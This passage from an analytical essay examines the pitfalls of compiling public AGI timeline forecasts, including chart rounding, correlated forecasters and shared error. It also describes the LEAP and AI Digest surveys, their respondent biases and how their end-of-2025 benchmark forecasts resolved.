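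Rounding to four points makes the chart easy to read, but a forecast from January 2026 can appear as "late 2025". Two people may then seem to have forecast at the same time although one had seen several more months of AI progress, and readers can't tell who moved first. Someone who went from 2030 to 2033 and back between two points in 2025 would look as if they had never moved. The finding about 2026 starts in January, which isn't one of the four points, so readers can't check it from the chart. A table of exact statement dates beside the chart would fix these problems.

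"Everyone who updated" leaves out an unknown number of people who looked at the same evidence and saw no reason to publish a new forecast. The compiler suggests that forecast dates moved earlier after ChatGPT, later while xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini dominated the news, and earlier again with Anthropic's progress. This explanation may be right, but the compiler fitted it afterwards to three swings among people who follow the same news.

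### When twenty entries count as two

Forecasters also read one another's forecasts. Suppose five people would independently expect AGI in 2034, 2040, 2046, 2052 and 2060. Then a well-known report forecasts 2030, and each of them moves halfway towards it. Their public forecasts become 2032, 2035, 2038, 2041 and 2045. The median is now eight years earlier, and the range has halved from 26 years to 13. A compiler who logs these forecasts along with the report has six entries that seem to support one another, but the five people changed their forecasts only because of the report.

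The agreement among the five forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasters moved towards the same report. Moving may still have been sensible if the report's writers knew more than the forecasters did, and the five forecasts may even be more accurate than before.

The effect can be calculated. Suppose each forecast misses the true date for two reasons: an error everyone shares, because they read the same things, and an error of their own. If each error has a standard deviation of 6 years, the standard deviation of the average of n forecasts is

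√(6² + 6²/n)

For one forecast, this is 8.5 years. For the average of twenty, it is 6.1 years. If the twenty forecasts were independent, with the same individual errors, it would be 1.9 years. Averaging cancels the separate errors but not the shared one, so even a thousand entries could not bring the figure below 6 years. The average of these twenty forecasts is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones.

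The records overlap. Three of FutureSearch's fifteen forecasters work at the AI Futures Project. Todd is also a member of LEAP, and Cotra and Wildeford both took part in the AI Digest survey. Sarma and colleagues argue that the move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. That is reasonable up to a point, but they call these methods "independent" even though people who answer surveys or trade on markets can read the models.

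A compiler can't measure how much each forecaster borrowed from others, but can record employers, co-authors and any forecast that the quotation cites. Users can then calculate the median twice, once with every entry and once with one entry per closely connected group. If the two medians differ by several years, one group of colleagues is strongly influencing the result.

### LEAP and the AI Digest survey

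LEAP has asked five or six questions about once a month since June 2025, and Murphy and colleagues plan to continue the survey for at least three years. The first three rounds drew 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive up to $2,000 a year, with prizes for accuracy and for well-explained answers. Every question comes with criteria for judging the outcome.

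The institute knows whom it invited, so it can compare them with the people who replied. In the first round, 28% of the experts who replied had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at leading AI labs, compared with 18% of those invited. The institute gives more weight to underrepresented groups, which barely changed the results. But it can't tell from weighting whether the lab employees who replied think like their colleagues who didn't. Someone compiling a spreadsheet of collected statements can't make this partial correction, because they have no list of the people who stayed silent.

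LEAP's April–May 2026 round included a question about AGI. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if they do. The Forecasting Research Institute reports 80% and 2047 for superforecasters. Both years assume that agreement comes before 2100, so they aren't comparable with medians that include the 20% chance that it doesn't. Someone who gave exactly the experts' answers would have an overall probability that reaches 50% in about 2057.

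The most recent published round, from June and July 2026, covered the benefits of AI under slow and rapid progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the experts' median forecast for combined deaths in 2050 from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria as 1.65 million if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. People speaking in public rarely give forecasts for both scenarios, and a compiler can't fill in the missing one.

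Answers to a fixed question can still be misread. One LEAP question asked what panel members would say in 2030 about the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers pointed out that it had misdescribed the answers.

The AI Digest runs its survey once a year, and anyone can answer. Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the 2025 edition, counts 421 forecasters, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter. Half expected AI that beats humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome. They don't represent AI experts in general, but their forecasts fell due within a year:

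| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
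| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right, and forecasters who expected human-level AI later did just as well as those who expected it sooner. A year of benchmark scores couldn't distinguish the two groups, partly because people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what high scores mean for human-level AI. The AI Futures Project remarks that a naive reading of the results would put AI on track for 2030, the forecasters' median date for human-level AI. The 2026 edition closed on 25 January, and its forecasts fall due at the end of this year.

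Neither survey can replace a collection of public statements. Leading AI labs are underrepresented in LEAP, but their heads regularly make public forecasts, often with reasons and to audiences that act on them. Surveys also can't collect forecasts from before they began. LEAP has nothing from before June 2025, while the MIRI dataset goes back to 1950.
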